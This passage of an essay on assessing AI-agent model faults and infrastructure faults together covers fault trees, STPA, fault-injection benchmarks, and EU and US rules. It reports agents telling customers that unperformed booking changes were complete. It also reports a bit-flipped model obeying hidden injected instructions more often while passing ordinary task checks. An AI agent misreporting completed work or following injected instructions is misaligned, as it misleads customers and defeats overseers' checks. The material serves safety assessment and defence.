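The method lets reviewers see that the billing agent's credential is too broad without having to imagine an attack. The agent should serve signed-in customers who ask about their own bills, and a credential that opens every account goes beyond that domain.

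Khlaaf also argues that fault trees and similar hardware techniques don't suit AI because its failures, like those of other software, aren't random. Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless use fault trees. Khlaaf's objection is strong against multiplying failure rates that nobody has measured, but weaker against using a tree to show which events must coincide, since that requires no rates.

| Method | Starting point | Result | Does it show combined faults? |
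|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A list of the system's aspects | Risk levels and a log of reasons | Yes, if assessors use the optional matrix |
| STPA | Losses and a diagram of control | Scenarios and constraints, without probabilities | Yes, especially when feedback is wrong |
| Operational design domain | A description of the intended use | A table of hazards, rated before and after repair | Yes, if an assessor thinks of them |
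| Paired table | Two teams' lists of faults | Pairs to repair | Only two at a time, and only listed faults |

A company could use STPA to find the faults and a paired table to compare them. It could then use probabilistic methods for the few pairs where the cost of a repair depends on how likely those pairs are.

### Breaking components on purpose

All these methods rely on people's expectations of what an agent will do. Fault injection tests those expectations by breaking a component while the agent works. Engineers first check that the agent can do a task under normal conditions. They then repeat the task with the fault, preferably many times, and compare the results. For the billing agent, they could use a copy of the database, make the refund tool issue a refund but return no response, and count the refunds.

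Netflix made chaos engineering famous by deliberately causing failures in its own live systems. Most tests of AI agents leave out such deliberate failures, known as fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares six earlier benchmarks and finds that five include no fault injection and the sixth includes only some.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a fault similar to the billing agent's false cancellation. An airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation but left the record as it was. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent using the tool treated the change as real, for example by telling the customer it was complete.

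The choice of model made a large difference. In all 29 of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation again before relying on the change, and it accepted the false report only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged record in 30 runs and accepted the false report every time. A security team that examines only the booking tool therefore can't tell how serious the infrastructure fault will be.

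He and colleagues warn against treating all 101 failures as cases of ignoring the evidence. In 57 of them, the agent never saw the unchanged record, and in 27 it saw the record only after relying on the change. In the other 17, it had seen the record beforehand. Preventing the 57 requires software that rereads the record automatically, while preventing the 17 requires a model that pays more attention to what it reads. In a related test, the team removed a cue that led agents to recheck the reservation, and the number that accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

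Making the evidence available isn't always enough. In another test, the tool gave the outbound flight and an impossibly early return date in the same reply. Agents accepted the date in all 149 runs.

In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed, but only about half of those where it returned bad data. A company that tests its agents only with crashes and timeouts will probably overestimate how well they handle faults.

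Researchers can also inject faults into the model itself. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, which is more than error-correcting memory can repair. Across more than 4,300 runs with such faults, agents sometimes recovered by noticing that a command had failed and correcting it. On average, the faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed hidden instructions.

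At least one dangerous fault did not show up in the average. Rubey and colleagues took a fault that had made an agent obey a hidden instruction and ran the damaged model on the whole set of tests. The success rate of attacks rose from 31% for the intact model to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in tasks based on the workplace chat program Slack. The damaged model scored 58% on ordinary tasks, slightly higher than the intact model's 56%, so a company that checked only whether its agent still did its job would have found nothing wrong.

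The team chose this fault because it had already caused harm, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. In a separate test, random faults raised one model's rate of harmful decisions from 33.3% to 42.2% but slightly lowered the rates of two others. The team says more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

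Finding rare combinations of model and infrastructure failures takes many test runs. If a fault leads to harm in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 63% chance of revealing the harm at least once, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

Fault injection, or breaking a component on purpose, can be dangerous with a capable agent. It recreates the situation that preceded two of Anthropic's four incidents, so the test environment must actually be isolated, not just described that way in the prompt.

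### Too many pairs

The most practical objection to joint assessment is the amount of work it takes. If a company lists 40 model faults and 60 infrastructure faults, it has 2,400 pairs to assess. At ten minutes a pair, that would take one person ten weeks. Adding a second infrastructure fault to each pair gives 70,800 combinations of three. STPA doesn't require listing every combination, but it is also laborious. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls its cost, rather than its value, the "binding constraint" on its use.

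Most pairs don't need ten minutes because the two faults are unrelated. A company can limit its review to pairs whose faults share a barrier or a cause. Suppose it has six barriers, each of which guards against five model faults and can fail because of any of four infrastructure faults. That leaves 120 pairs, or 20 hours of work, plus any pairs with a common cause.

Grouping faults by their effect also helps. A late reply affects the billing agent the same way whether an overloaded server or a cut cable caused it, so both faults can go in one column for late replies. This might reduce sixty infrastructure faults to six effects, such as a wrong reply, a missing check or too much access. But the groups don't show which faults share a cause, so the company has to record that elsewhere.

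Software can do some of the searching. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes an existing tool that injects combinations of faults and a technique that focuses on the dependencies most likely to spoil a result. AI could also draft the analysis, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that does this and finds new hazards, including a report going out before anyone has resolved its errors.

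Google's experience suggests that the work is manageable for a large company. Google spent engineer-weeks on each STPA analysis and found hundreds of scenarios that could have caused outages. It doesn't say how many of them would have happened, so the benefit is hard to weigh against the effort. A small company whose chatbot only reads out opening hours can reasonably skip the analysis, since the chatbot can do little harm.

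Examining only selected pairs is reliable only if people know what the barriers and causes are. At PocketOS, nobody knew that a token for managing web domains could delete the database, so no one would have paired it with a deletion. Checking a random sample of the rejected pairs gives limited reassurance. If 50 random pairs out of the remaining 2,280 were harmless, as many as 130 of the others could still matter, at 95% confidence. The company should therefore test what each credential can actually do before deciding which pairs to leave out.

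### Specialists and shared responsibility

Another objection is that specialists do better work separately. Someone who knows how models misbehave may know little about network permissions, and a joint team may examine both superficially. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can rarely have both depth and breadth, and they choose breadth. Khlaaf notes that safety and security specialists use different approaches for good reasons, and that people who borrow methods from the other field often misapply them.

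Separate teams can still do a joint assessment. The billing company's specialists worked separately and then compared their lists. The model team only has to tell the security team which wrong actions the agent has taken in tests and how often, and the security team only has to explain what each credential permits and what happens when each check fails. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend that assessors rate risks on their own before discussing the largest differences, so that nobody simply follows the most confident colleague.

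Shared risks can also make it unclear who is responsible. If a double refund is caused partly by the agent and partly by the refund tool, each team may wait for the other to fix the problem. In the electricity grid case that Thapa and colleagues describe, the response is delayed because it is unclear whether the AI vendor or the grid operator should act.

The company can deal with this by making one person responsible for each pair that matters, normally whoever owns the barrier. The owner of the refund tool would add the unique numbers, even though the model's repeated calls are half of the problem. Because this rule decides who does the work rather than who is to blame, the teams can agree on it before they agree on the cause. Without a table, responsibility for the double refunds would have been no clearer, because nobody would have known about the problem.

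The objection is harder to answer when the faults are in different companies' systems. The internet provider may rent its model from one company and its database from another, and neither has to reveal its list of faults. The provider can still inject faults from its own side, for example by delaying the tool's replies, and it can limit what the agent may do. But it can't examine a common cause within a supplier's systems if the supplier won't describe them.

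### European rules

Few companies would assess a model and its infrastructure together if the rules allowed separate assessments. The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a joint assessment for some systems. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. It requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both in the system and in the environment where it operates, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. An example of such a fault in the environment is a refund tool that issues a refund but returns no response.

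The same article requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that attackers can also exploit the system's underlying digital infrastructure, which providers should take into account "as appropriate". Recitals help to interpret the law but don't create duties of their own.

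Article 15 therefore links the two risks in principle but doesn't prescribe a method for assessing them together, so a provider could describe the model's errors in one chapter and its security in another. The article also wouldn't help the internet provider's customers, because answering questions about broadband bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It proposed delaying Article 15 without changing its requirements on faults and infrastructure.

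Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to assess systemic risks is broad enough to include the theft of a dangerous model, but the article does not require the provider to use its evaluation results when deciding how much security the model's weights need.

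DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial companies, has applied since January 2025. If the billing agent belonged to a bank, the bank would have to record which functions depend on which systems and suppliers, test those systems, and consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. DORA has no separate rules for AI, so the agent would be treated like any other software. The bank would therefore assess the model and its infrastructure together, but the people responsible for the assessment may know little about how models can go wrong.

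DORA's definition of an incident suits combined faults because it includes a series of linked events as well as single events, but they must compromise the security of the bank's systems. Double refunds after a timeout would probably qualify if they corrupted the bank's records, but an agent's wrongly refusing refunds might not if every system was working normally. The bank must also analyse the root cause of major incidents. If it looks for only one cause, it could end up in the same argument that Amazon and the Financial Times had over Kiro.

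### American rules

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organisations to manage AI risks together with others, such as cybersecurity and privacy, and to consider every component of an AI system, including third-party software. But its measurement section lists safety as one item and security and resilience as another, so an organisation can complete both without comparing them. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise such frameworks for concentrating on an organisation's processes and giving little help with estimating risk, and they offer their own method to fill the gap.

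In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first task makes models, data and agents part of the security team's ordinary work, so the team would have to consider the billing agent's credential together with its vulnerability to hidden instructions. The profile is less suited to mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's involvement, such as a mistaken refund, because they aren't cyberattacks. An organisation would need both documents and would have to connect them itself.

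California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, again as a separate item, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on the Californian law and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

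One of California's incident categories is a compound risk by definition, because unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. This keeps trivial events out of the reports, but it also leaves out near misses from which regulators could learn how the two risks combine. A developer whose weights had been stolen would not have to report the theft under this category until somebody had used the model to hurt people, when it would be too late to warn them.
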